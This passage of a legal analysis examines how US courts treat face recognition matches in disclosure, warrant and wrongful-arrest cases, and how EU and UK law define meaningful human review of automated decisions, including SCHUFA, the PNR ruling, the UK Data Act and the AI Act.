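The danger in *Arteaga* exists even when police are careful and the witness is honest. A search puts someone first even if the robber is not in the database, and police may then place that look-alike in a photo array with five fillers, other men who fit a general description. A witness who remembers the robber's face imperfectly and picks the most similar photo will probably pick the look-alike, because software has already searched a large collection of photographs for the same resemblance.

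Some invented figures illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. If the police suspected an innocent man because of, say, a tip about his car, he would resemble the robber no more than the fillers do, so witnesses might pick him 10 per cent of the time. A witness would then be six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If the police instead found the innocent man through a face search, and witnesses picked him 40 per cent of the time, a witness would be only one and a half times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one.

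A second witness does not solve the problem. If two people choose independently, their combined choices favour guilt by 36 to 1 after the tip, but by only 2.25 to 1 after the face search. And in *Arteaga*, the two witnesses had talked to each other about the robbery, and Cardozo had watched the footage two or three times before she saw the photographs.

The ACLU argues that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. The psychologist Fitzgerald (2026) uses the case of Beau Burgess to explain how such leads increase the risk of mistakes. Software wrongly matched Burgess, and police then obtained an eyewitness identification from a set of photographs. The case shows that a witness may confirm a false match, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

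Not every later identification has this weakness. A sister who recognises her brother in security footage relies on years of knowing him rather than on the software's match. Fingerprints, stolen goods or a phone's location would also be independent evidence, because an innocent person's resemblance to the robber would not produce them.

### What cross-examination can repair

Prosecutors reply that criminal trials already have ways of exposing a mistaken witness. The trial judge in *Arteaga* found several faults in how detectives showed the photographs, but thought cross-examination and a jury instruction could address them. A defence lawyer can ask about the lighting, the robber's hat and the three weeks between the robbery and the identification. Jurors also hear the other evidence, which may be strong enough to make a mistaken identification implausible.

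This is a good reason not to exclude every identification that follows a match, but a weaker reason to withhold information about the match, because the defence needs it for cross-examination. Even an honest witness probably does not know that software chose one of the six faces for its likeness to the robber, so she cannot tell the court. A detective may know little more about the match than the analyst in *Lynch* knew about the star ratings.

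Some defendants will not want the jury to hear about the software, because jurors told that a computer matched the defendant to the perpetrator might give the match too much weight. For a similar reason, New Jersey generally forbids police to tell jurors why they put a defendant's photograph in an array, as this hints at evidence of guilt that the jury has not seen. Defence lawyers need to know enough about the search to decide whether attacking it is worth the risk of the jury learning about the match.

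### Rulings since *Arteaga*

New Jersey's highest court issued the most important recent ruling in June 2026, in a murder case. An informant watched footage from near the scene, recognised two men he knew as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and supplied their Instagram names. Police ran Fat Daddy's profile picture through a face search and, according to an officer's report, got "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. But one search had ranked Miles eighth out of ten, while another put five pictures of him in the top five places.

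Signorelli (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey*, argued that the search was irrelevant. The informant's details would have led police to Miles anyway. His sister, a former girlfriend and a local man had then recognised him in other footage without seeing anything the software produced, and the prosecution would not mention the match at trial. This argument is strong on the question of who appears in the footage, much stronger than it would have been in *Arteaga*, where the witnesses were strangers to the suspect.

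In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) nevertheless held for a unanimous court that the defence was entitled to know which software the police had used and how they had used it. No witness had identified Miles as the gunman, and several men had been nearby. The record did not show whether the police had ever looked up Parkz's picture. Information about the search could help Miles argue that detectives had settled on him too early, or that one of the other candidates was the real Fat Daddy. Fasciale wrote that, in most cases, such basic information is "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial".

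He also narrowed *Arteaga*. Lower courts had begun to treat its thirteen items as a checklist, but Fasciale said that what a defendant may obtain depends on the case. If the prosecution shows good cause to protect a trade secret such as source code, the defendant must show a particular need for it. Arteaga had an expert to explain that need, whereas Miles's lawyer told the justices that he did not know how helpful the code would be. This seems reasonable, because most defence lawyers will learn more from the search image, the candidate list and published error rates than from source code.

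A Maryland court went further in 2025, because prosecutors could not supply even basic details of a face recognition search. Craig Johnson had spent nearly a year in jail awaiting trial for robbing a phone shop when prosecutors disclosed, about a week before the trial, that police had used face recognition to find him. They produced a three-page email and said they did not know which program the police had used. The victim had not identified Johnson before trial, but in court she said she was 100 per cent certain. Judge Nazarian (2025), in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, reversed the conviction. Prosecutors had never planned to mention the match, but it still mattered because it had prompted the surveillance of Johnson's home, the search and the arrest. The trial judge had offered a postponement, but more time would not have helped the defence, which still had nothing to examine.

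The opinion is unreported, so it does not bind other Maryland courts. But according to *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (Berman, 2026), the state's prosecutors must now disclose the use of face recognition without waiting for a request. A Maryland statute also limits how they may use it in court and lets judges exclude evidence as a sanction.

New York trial courts have reached different results. In *People v. Shah* (2025), as Signorelli describes it, a judge followed *Reyes* and refused disclosure because police had used the software only as an investigative tool and the victim had picked the defendant from a photo array. A look-alike can mislead a witness in exactly that situation. In *People v. Zuhdi A.*, the court dismissed the charges after investigators used face recognition without authorisation and prosecutors failed to pursue and disclose relevant records,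 according to Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*.

### A limit on the police that can also shield the match

In *Reyes*, treating the match as a lead worked both for and against the defendant. The detective could not arrest Reyes on a lead alone, so he had to look at the file, where he found the tattoos. But Dwyer also cited the match's role as a lead as a reason for refusing information about the software. The less a prosecutor relies on a match in court, the easier it is to argue that its accuracy is irrelevant, even if the police would never have found the defendant without it.

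*Miles* separates these two effects in New Jersey. Police there can still treat a match as only a lead, but prosecutors usually cannot withhold the basic facts about the search on that ground. The defence should also learn who ran the search and receive any notes comparing the defendant with the other candidates, because those notes are the closest thing to a record of how a person chose one face from the list.

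Disclosure still depends on what the police kept. In *People v Knight* (Hecht, 2020), a New York burglary case, a detective had looked at and saved only the first thirteen candidates. The judge accepted those as sufficient because no witness had seen any of the pictures. If an analyst picks one face out of ten without recording why, the defence has ten photographs but no explanation of the choice.

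## A face match as the ground for arrest or search: US probable cause rulings

A prosecutor who keeps a face match out of a trial must still prove the case with other evidence, but when police ask for a warrant earlier on, the match may be almost all they have. The officer must give the judge an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts that amount to probable cause. That standard is well below proof of guilt. For a search, it requires only "a fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. Some judges have nonetheless refused to accept that a name from face recognition software meets it.

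### An arrest with nothing behind the match

In 2024 Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he accuses Kilmer of relying solely on a face match without adequately checking it. He also alleges that Florence police policy treated matches only as leads and barred officers from establishing a suspect's identity from a match alone.

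Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which shields American officials from many claims for damages unless the plaintiff shows a violation of clearly established law. He argued that Osorio had not shown one. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit and denied Kilmer immunity at this stage. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

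Nobody has yet proved Osorio's account. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Kilmer may still produce evidence that he checked the match. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts. The denial of immunity is still notable, because officers often escape liability when no earlier case closely resembles theirs, and few earlier cases involved face matches.

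Meredith's phrase "conclusion by AI" slightly overstates what the software does. The software can detect that two faces look alike, but a person has to conclude that the man at the bank was Osorio. According to Osorio, Kilmer was entirely free to reject the match but concluded that he was the man without investigating.

A judge's approval of the warrant did not protect Kilmer either. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued it if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. A judge reviewing a warrant application can reject a false match, but usually knows only what the detective chooses to disclose.

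### The "identification" in *Tolbert*

A murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, shows how much an affidavit can leave out. On 14 February 2024, a man in dark Adidas clothes shot Blake Story twice on a street covered by police cameras. The gunman retreated towards 403 East 152nd Street, then came back a few minutes later in different trousers and seemed to search the ground. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man whose build, hairstyle, clothes and walk resembled the gunman's leave the area of the building and go to a shop.

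The detectives took stills from the shop's video and sent them to a regional intelligence unit called the Fusion Center. It searched for the face with Clearview AI, a commercial service that holds pictures scraped from the internet. According to an ACLU brief supporting the defendant, the detectives got back at least eight candidate photographs and an email naming Qeyeon Tolbert as a "likely match" because of "similar facial features". The results carried a disclaimer that investigators should treat them as leads and verify any identification independently.

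Detective Michael Legg applied for a search warrant the same day. *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) reproduces his affidavit, in which he swore that, "utilizing the Fusion center", police had "received an identification" of the suspect, who was on parole at an apartment on East 152nd Street. He did not mention face recognition, the other photographs or the disclaimer. A judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit in the apartment. Prosecutors charged Tolbert with aggravated murder.

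In January 2025 the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, suppressed everything the officers had found, so prosecutors could not use it at trial. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, he compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause on its own. He said that a judge who knew the information was "admittedly unreliable" would have seen a red flag.

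Comparing a face match to an informant's tip works up to a point. When police rely on an informant, a judge considers how truthful the person is and how they know what they claim. For a face search, the judge would similarly consider how often the software makes mistakes and whether the picture was good enough to search with. The ACLU argues that the picture was poor because the man in the shop was far from the camera and seemed to be looking away. Nobody reading Legg's affidavit would have known to ask about this. But an informant may also give police details to check, such as where the suspect will be tomorrow, while a face search returns only faces and any records attached to them.

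Prosecutors appealed, saying in court documents quoted by the news site The Record that McMonagle had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge". Ohio requires prosecutors to certify something like this before they can appeal such an order, but the pistol was plainly important evidence.

### What the appeal court sent back

Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the suppression order in September 2025 without deciding whether Legg had probable cause. Judge Calabrese held that McMonagle had not made the findings the law requires.

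Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must prove that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether it would. The court then removes the false material and asks whether the rest of the affidavit would still justify the warrant. McMonagle had made no finding on either question.

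Tolbert also relied on *State v. Castagnola* (2015), in which a detective assumed that a suspect had looked up an address on his computer rather than his phone. The detective did not tell the judge this was an assumption. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the suppression of what police found on the computer, because a judge must have a chance to test any significant inference an officer draws. An inference is more likely to be significant if it bears directly on probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complex. Calabrese told the trial court to decide whether Legg had hidden an inference of this kind.

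According to the ACLU, Legg made an inference when he changed "likely match" to "identification". The ACLU compares his wording with *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a federal case from Pennsylvania in which a witness told police that a man in a photograph looked "an awful lot like" someone he had seen throw a punch. The officer wrote that the witness had "recognized" the man, and the court found this misleading. Legg similarly made a tentative result look certain, although he also had other reasons to suspect Tolbert, and the State denies that he wrote anything false.

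The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and the State appealed a second time. The ACLU filed its brief in that appeal in April 2026.

### What Legg could have told the judge

Legg may have had better grounds than he gave in his affidavit. Detectives had been watching the area around 403 East 152nd Street before they sent any picture to the Fusion Center. If the search then returned someone who lived in that building, the address strongly supported the match. Clearview holds more than 70 billion pictures, according to the ACLU, and an unrelated look-alike from a collection that size would be very unlikely to live there.

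McMonagle gave this little weight. He called the reference to parole "a little poison" in the affidavit. A suspect's parole status could indeed prejudice a judge, but the address was much stronger evidence than the status. Tolbert disputes the address, saying that a state police database did not list the apartment as his parole address. He also says that video from the night of the murder shows the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363.

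Even a correct address would show only that the software had correctly identified the shopper. Nobody had used it on the gunman's face. To connect the shopper with the murder, detectives relied on the direction the gunman ran and their own comparison of the two men's build, hair, clothes and walk.

The State argues that police did not need a name because they were searching a home. They had seen the suspect use the front door of 403 East 152nd Street, which opens directly into Apartment 1. This is a strong argument, but Legg never told the judge where the door led. If he had, the face match might have been unnecessary. Instead, he described a three-storey building with several homes in it, and a connection to the whole building does not justify searching one apartment. The ACLU therefore contends that only the supposed identification linked the suspect to Apartment 1 in the affidavit.

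The Fusion Center's disclaimer may have encouraged Legg's silence. Under it, officers had to verify a match but could not share the results outside their agency or use them as admissible evidence in "any court filing". A detective who followed these instructions would have had to leave the match out of the application and rely on other evidence. Legg used the result but hid where it came from. When the trial court reconsidered the case, it held that a warrant application is a court filing covered by the disclaimer. That reason is weak, since a software company's disclaimer does not limit what judges may consider, and warrants often rest on information that would be inadmissible at trial. The ACLU says its own argument does not depend on it.

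### A tip that could stand alone

A Minnesota judge set aside an unreliable face match and considered the remaining evidence. In May 2020, during the unrest after the murder of George Floyd, a man carried a large television out of a clinic in Saint Paul. Police sent a still from the security footage to an analyst at the Hennepin County Sheriff's Office, whose software returned 20 booking photographs. She ruled out several people, compared the still with pictures of Gerald Archambault, and suggested him as a possible lead. She did not keep the search results.

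Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the face recognition evidence in September 2024, in an order that the ACLU attached to its *Tolbert* brief. After a full day of evidence, he found that neither the software nor the analyst's process produced reliable and consistent results. But he refused to dismiss the burglary charge, because police had an independent tip naming Archambault, which was enough for probable cause.

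Gordon's ruling helps the police because a bad match need not ruin a case in which they have other evidence. It also gives other judges a simple method, similar to the last step of *Franks*, in which they disregard the match and decide whether the remaining facts are enough. The method works if the tipster did not know about the match. If the tipster had named Archambault only after an officer showed them his photograph and said that a computer had picked him, removing the match from the file would not remove its influence on the tip.

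### What corroboration must be independent of

Corroboration of a face match has to come from something other than the resemblance that produced it. Legg's colleagues compared the shop's stills with other images of Tolbert to "independently verify" the match, but an innocent look-alike might have passed the same test. A second face recognition program searching with the same picture could also repeat the first one's mistake.

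Corroboration should also come from people who do not know what the software suggested. An analyst who has seen a colleague's result may look for reasons to agree with it.

Photo arrays are the hardest case because police can point to a real witness. Courts generally accept an unequivocal eyewitness identification as probable cause. When a detective shows a victim the software's candidate and the victim confidently chooses that person, the detective will reasonably feel that the victim has confirmed the match. But, as in *Arteaga*, the witness may be choosing a look-alike. Gordon's method will not reveal this problem if the judge removes the match from the affidavit but leaves in the witness's choice.

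Police in Detroit used such an array in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom they wrongly arrested in 2023. The ACLU argues in *Woodruff v. Oliver* that the faulty match tainted the whole investigation and that the police lacked probable cause. The federal court in her suit wrote in August 2025 that searches with current technology "may be fundamentally unreliable", because of flaws in the software and mistakes by the people operating it. That warning concerns the search, not whether a detective may rely on a witness who later picks the same person. On that question, a low standard such as probable cause favours the detective.

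In a pending Florida case, a man named Dillon is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach after police arrested him in an investigation into the luring of a child. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application relied on a false face match and on a photo array tainted by that match. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the city.

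### Distance as a cheap check

Police could have treated Dillon's address as a warning that the match might be wrong. Most wrong candidates from a national database search will live far from the crime, because most people do, whereas many offenders live nearby.

A candidate's address can help a detective judge whether a face match is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the people who commit a certain kind of theft live within 100 miles of it, and that 1 per cent of the people in the database do. A correct candidate would then be 80 times as likely as a wrong one to live nearby, and a wrong candidate would be about five times as likely as a correct one to live further away (99 per cent against 20). A distant address does not clear anyone, since thieves sometimes travel, but a detective should then look for evidence that the candidate had been in the area.

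Dillon's case is one of several in which a match led police to someone far from the crime. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Agraz (2026), in *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*, reports that she sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. Lipps alleges that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Her claims have not yet gone to trial.

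Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 over fraudulent bank withdrawals in Maryland, where she had never been. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, Maryland police had obtained a warrant after software flagged her as a "possible match" to a picture from a bank's security camera. She spent six months in jail. Phone records, work schedules or card payments can often show where someone was on a particular day, and police can seek them before an arrest as easily as a defence lawyer can afterwards.

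Innocent people who sue may get compensation without a ruling. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, who sued the city and settled in 2024. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), his lawyers wrote that officers had later admitted the computer was wrong. That admission suggests the officers blamed the computer, although police made the arrest.

### Grand juries that hear part of the story

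A prosecutor can also put a case to a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone. Grand jurors are independent of the police, but they rarely hear from the defence and depend on the prosecutor's account of the evidence.

A judge in Phoenix, Arizona, recently sent parts of a cold case back because of what a grand jury had heard. According to Hoodline's *Phoenix cold case breakthrough blows up after face ID falls apart* (2026), a face search produced about 250 possible matches before investigators settled on a 2011 booking photograph of Javier Lorenzano-Nunez. Prosecutors told the grand jury that his name and the name on a 1998 record were aliases for the same man. Police found him in Tijuana, and authorities had him extradited. His lawyers said investigators could not place him in Arizona, and that DNA, fingerprint and handwriting tests had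 excluded him from the items examined.

An indictment like this one and a judge's signature on a warrant are both human decisions made after a match, but neither is new evidence that the match is correct. Grand jurors who are told that police have identified a suspect, but not about the other 249 faces, have no reason to doubt the identification.

### Rules against arrest on a match alone

Police policies have long prohibited officers from treating a face match as probable cause. A template the US Department of Justice published in 2017 includes such a rule, as the ACLU points out, and so does the Fusion Center's policy. Florence had one too, if Osorio's account is right. Yet some officers have described uncorroborated results as a "100% match", according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial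 bias* (2025).

A department can discipline an officer who breaks its policy, but the person arrested cannot usually have a case dismissed for that reason alone. The policy can still help a plaintiff or defendant as evidence of what the officer knew. Under *Franks*, Tolbert must show that Legg was at least reckless, and a disclaimer Legg had received is good evidence that he knew the match was only a lead. Kilmer will find it harder to say he thought a match was enough if his own department had told him otherwise.

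Shared responsibility also weakens these policies. The Record reports that the Cleveland police said the Fusion Center, not the police, had decided to use face recognition. The Center had told investigators to verify the result themselves. Each agency could therefore say the other was responsible for checking it.

A statute can give the rule more force, especially if it specifies how judges should treat a warrant that violates it. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. The wording of such laws matters because an officer can comply with a ban on arrests based "solely" on a match by adding a photo array or his own comparison of the pictures. A stricter law would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a fingerprint or a phone's location. It would also require the officer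 to disclose the face recognition search, so that the judge knows which evidence needs to be independent of it.

That stricter rule would sometimes stop the police from arresting a guilty person whose face is the only clue. It could reasonably include an exception for cases where someone who knows the suspect well recognises him without having heard about the match.

### Face recognition apps in immigration enforcement

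Rules about warrant applications do little when officers can act without a warrant. *Clearview stories*, by Cushing and Masnick, discusses a leaked document, obtained by the news site 404 Media, that lists the surveillance tools available to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tools include face recognition apps that can identify people. Access to an app does not show how officers use it, and an officer might treat a match as a reason to ask for documents or as conclusive proof of identity.

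Immigration officers can often make arrests without a judge's approval. When they do, a court has no affidavit to compare later with what the officer knew. A person who says the app was wrong would need some other record of the stop: the officer's photo, the result on the screen, and whatever the officer did to check it before the arrest.

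## How much human involvement European and UK law requires

American judges reviewing a warrant based on a face match look at what other evidence the police had. European data protection law also sets a threshold for the official's own contribution. A decision that falls below it counts as solely automated, even if the official signed it. The EU and the UK attach different consequences to such decisions, and neither has specified exactly how much involvement is enough.

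### Article 22 and the regulators' test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Software that refuses an online loan application is the standard example. Although worded as a right, the article works as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

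The GDPR does not cover police and prosecutors when they process data to deal with crime, but a separate 2016 EU directive places a similar ban on them.

Human oversight must be more than a token gesture for a decision to fall outside the ban on "solely" automated decisions, according to the EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (Article 29 Working Party, 2017). The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. If "solely" were read literally, an organisation could avoid the ban by having someone click "confirm" on every result. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary from a privacy professionals' association, an organisation cannot escape the ban by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

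A clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from a score lacks authority. A clerk who may depart from it but doesn't understand it lacks competence, and one who sees only the score has not considered all the relevant data. A clerk who has the authority, the training and the whole file but clicks "confirm" without reading does not exercise the discretion they have.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggested that organisations look for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. These reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement alone proves little. Regulators' guidance does not bind courts, but judges have examined human involvement in similar terms in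 disputes over Uber and Austria's employment service.

### When the score is itself the decision

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions.

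The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the body receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract with the person. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Software had produced the score, and the score significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans when it was too low.

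If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 because it had not refused anyone, and the bank could try to avoid the article by having an employee sign each refusal. The applicant would then lose her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR attaches to automated decisions. Even if the bank's refusal fell under Article 22, the bank generally could not explain a score whose formula it had never seen. The CJEU therefore applied Article 22 to the agency that knew the formula, which made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless an exception covered it.

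The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* relied on one judge's account of his own reasons. The CJEU relied on a pattern across many loan applications, much as the US Supreme Court did with sentencing figures in *Peugh*. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, however, the CJEU took this pattern from the German court's factual findings. The CJEU did not say how often a refusal must follow a low score before a lender "draws strongly" on it. A high refusal rate also does not prove that lenders ignore everything else, because people with low scores may have other weaknesses in their applications. Refusal rates for applicants with low scores but otherwise strong files would be better evidence. If banks refused nearly all of these applicants, the score would almost certainly be deciding the outcome.

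### What *Ligue des droits humains* demanded of reviewers

A year and a half before *SCHUFA*, the CJEU accepted a large automated screening system partly because people reviewed its results. EU law requires airlines to hand over booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR). A national passenger information unit compares the records with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the CJEU's press release on *Ligue des droits humains*, explains that the judges limited these powers to what is strictly necessary.

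EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the screening wrongly identifies five out of six of the people it flags. The CJEU acknowledged a "fairly substantial" number of false positives and held that the system's suitability essentially depends on human verification working properly.

The judges said that proper verification requires staff to examine every hit individually for mistakes and discriminatory results. Staff may pass a name to the police or another authority only if their review leaves a reasonable suspicion. Each country must set clear rules for these reviews, with objective criteria so that different reviewers treat similar cases alike. The unit needs enough staff and equipment, and must keep records of the reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful. An authority considering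 action against a passenger must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's result.

The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs work. These requirements go well beyond the assurance in *Bridges* that an officer looks at each match, because they give reviewers a standard for rejecting a result and courts a record to examine.

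The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. The court said that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the individual review may become redundant. The ruling rests on the directive's requirement that criteria be "pre-determined", so it does not ban machine learning in general. The concern about opacity applies more strongly to risk scores than to face matches, because an officer can at least compare the two photographs.

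The judges set these standards by interpreting the directive and did not examine how any unit's staff worked. EDRi objected to treating manual review as enough to justify such an error-prone system. The high error rate would at least make careless reviewing easy to spot. If 500 of every 600 hits are wrong, a unit that forwards 300 of those 600 must be including at least 200 people whom the software wrongly identified.

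### The French decisions on human control

France's Constitutional Council, which can review legislation before it takes effect, has twice upheld laws on algorithms partly because people remained in control. The wording of both decisions concerns control of the system more than a careful check of each result.

In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allows public authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. It cannot rely solely on the algorithm if secrecy prevents that explanation or if the processing involves sensitive data. Anyone who objects can bring an administrative appeal, which the authority may not decide by algorithm alone. The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it,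 so that it can explain in detail how it applied the algorithm to a particular person. An algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

Decision 2023-850 DC concerned the Paris Olympics law, which authorised a trial of software that analyses video for preset events, such as abandoned objects or crowd surges. The law prohibited facial recognition, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The Council noted that the legislature had kept the software's development, use and modification under permanent human control. It did not say how closely an operator must look at the video before sending officers to the scene.

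The Council reviewed both laws before anyone had applied them, so it had no decisions or alerts to examine. It accepted the laws' requirement of human control without evidence that officials would exercise that control well.

### The UK rule since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act's provisions on automated decisions, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and it includes risk scoring.

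UK law is less strict than EU law about decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In most areas, an organisation may make significant decisions this way if it tells the people affected about them and lets those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply to decisions based on sensitive information, such as health data or biometric data used to identify someone.

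The police have parallel rules, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police may withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling someone about an automated decision would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This official review replaces the person's own chance to object, and the person may never know that it happened.

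For the intelligence services, Parliament chose a purely formal test. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an analyst approved every result unread, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated, because the analyst could have rejected them. Outside the intelligence services, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such a declaration could settle in advance a question that would otherwise depend on evidence of what officials did.

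The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the most detailed account of "meaningful" human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). Under the draft, a person should review the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the relevant data. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft in May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a later statutory code and does not cover police or intelligence work.

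The ICO has also examined how employers use scores in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was making them. In one case study, a manager could see every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated those rejections as solely automated. The same person using the same system can therefore be meaningfully involved in some decisions but not in others.

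### The EU AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates how companies design AI systems and how organisations use them. Its human oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing and credit assessment. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

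An inspector can more easily confirm that an override button works than that a tired official remains aware of a bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more generally that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to checking whether oversight is effective.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But police, border and migration authorities can be exempt if the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption covers the officials most likely to stop or arrest someone because of a match.

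The European Commission's *Article 26* covers police searches of recorded images. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match from such a search, and they must document each use of the system in the relevant police file. The word "solely" still allows decisions based partly on a match, as do the American rules against arrest on a match alone.

None of these duties applied in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation (EUR-Lex), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here. Systems in service before that date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement.

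Most of the AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discuss one of them, a ban on using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The same chapter of the Act already forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a live biometric match. The equivalent rule for recorded images will not apply until the end of 2027.

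### Two hundred files a day

A hypothetical caseworker handles benefit claims using software that gives each claim a fraud score and recommends paying or refusing it. She approves 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, an average of one every two minutes and fifteen seconds if she takes no breaks. She can reject any of them but seldom does. Not all of these tests would govern a benefits office, but applying each to her work shows how much they differ.

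| Test | What it requires | Result for the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| UK rule for the intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | She passes even if she reads nothing |
| Regulators' test under Article 22 | Authority, competence, attention to all relevant data, and more than a token gesture | It depends on what she reads and understands in the time |
| *SCHUFA* | No strong reliance on an automated score | The score is probably the decision if another body supplies it and she almost always follows it |
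| *Ligue des droits humains* | Individual review under objective criteria, with records | She fails without written criteria and records, however careful she is |
| French decision of 2018 | Explanation, a human appeal and control of the algorithm | Her approval is unnecessary if the agency meets the conditions |
| UK Act, as the ICO's draft explains it | Meaningful involvement in every decision | She fails on each file that she approves from the score alone |
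| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, question and override | The system may pass, because the article sets no limit on her workload |

The number of files does not by itself determine whether there is enough human involvement under the regulators' test or the UK Act. Two minutes may be enough for a one-page claim with a payslip attached, but not for one that depends on a long medical report. *SCHUFA* is also less useful if the agency calculates the scores itself, because the gap that worried the CJEU arose when one organisation held the scoring formula and another made the final decision.

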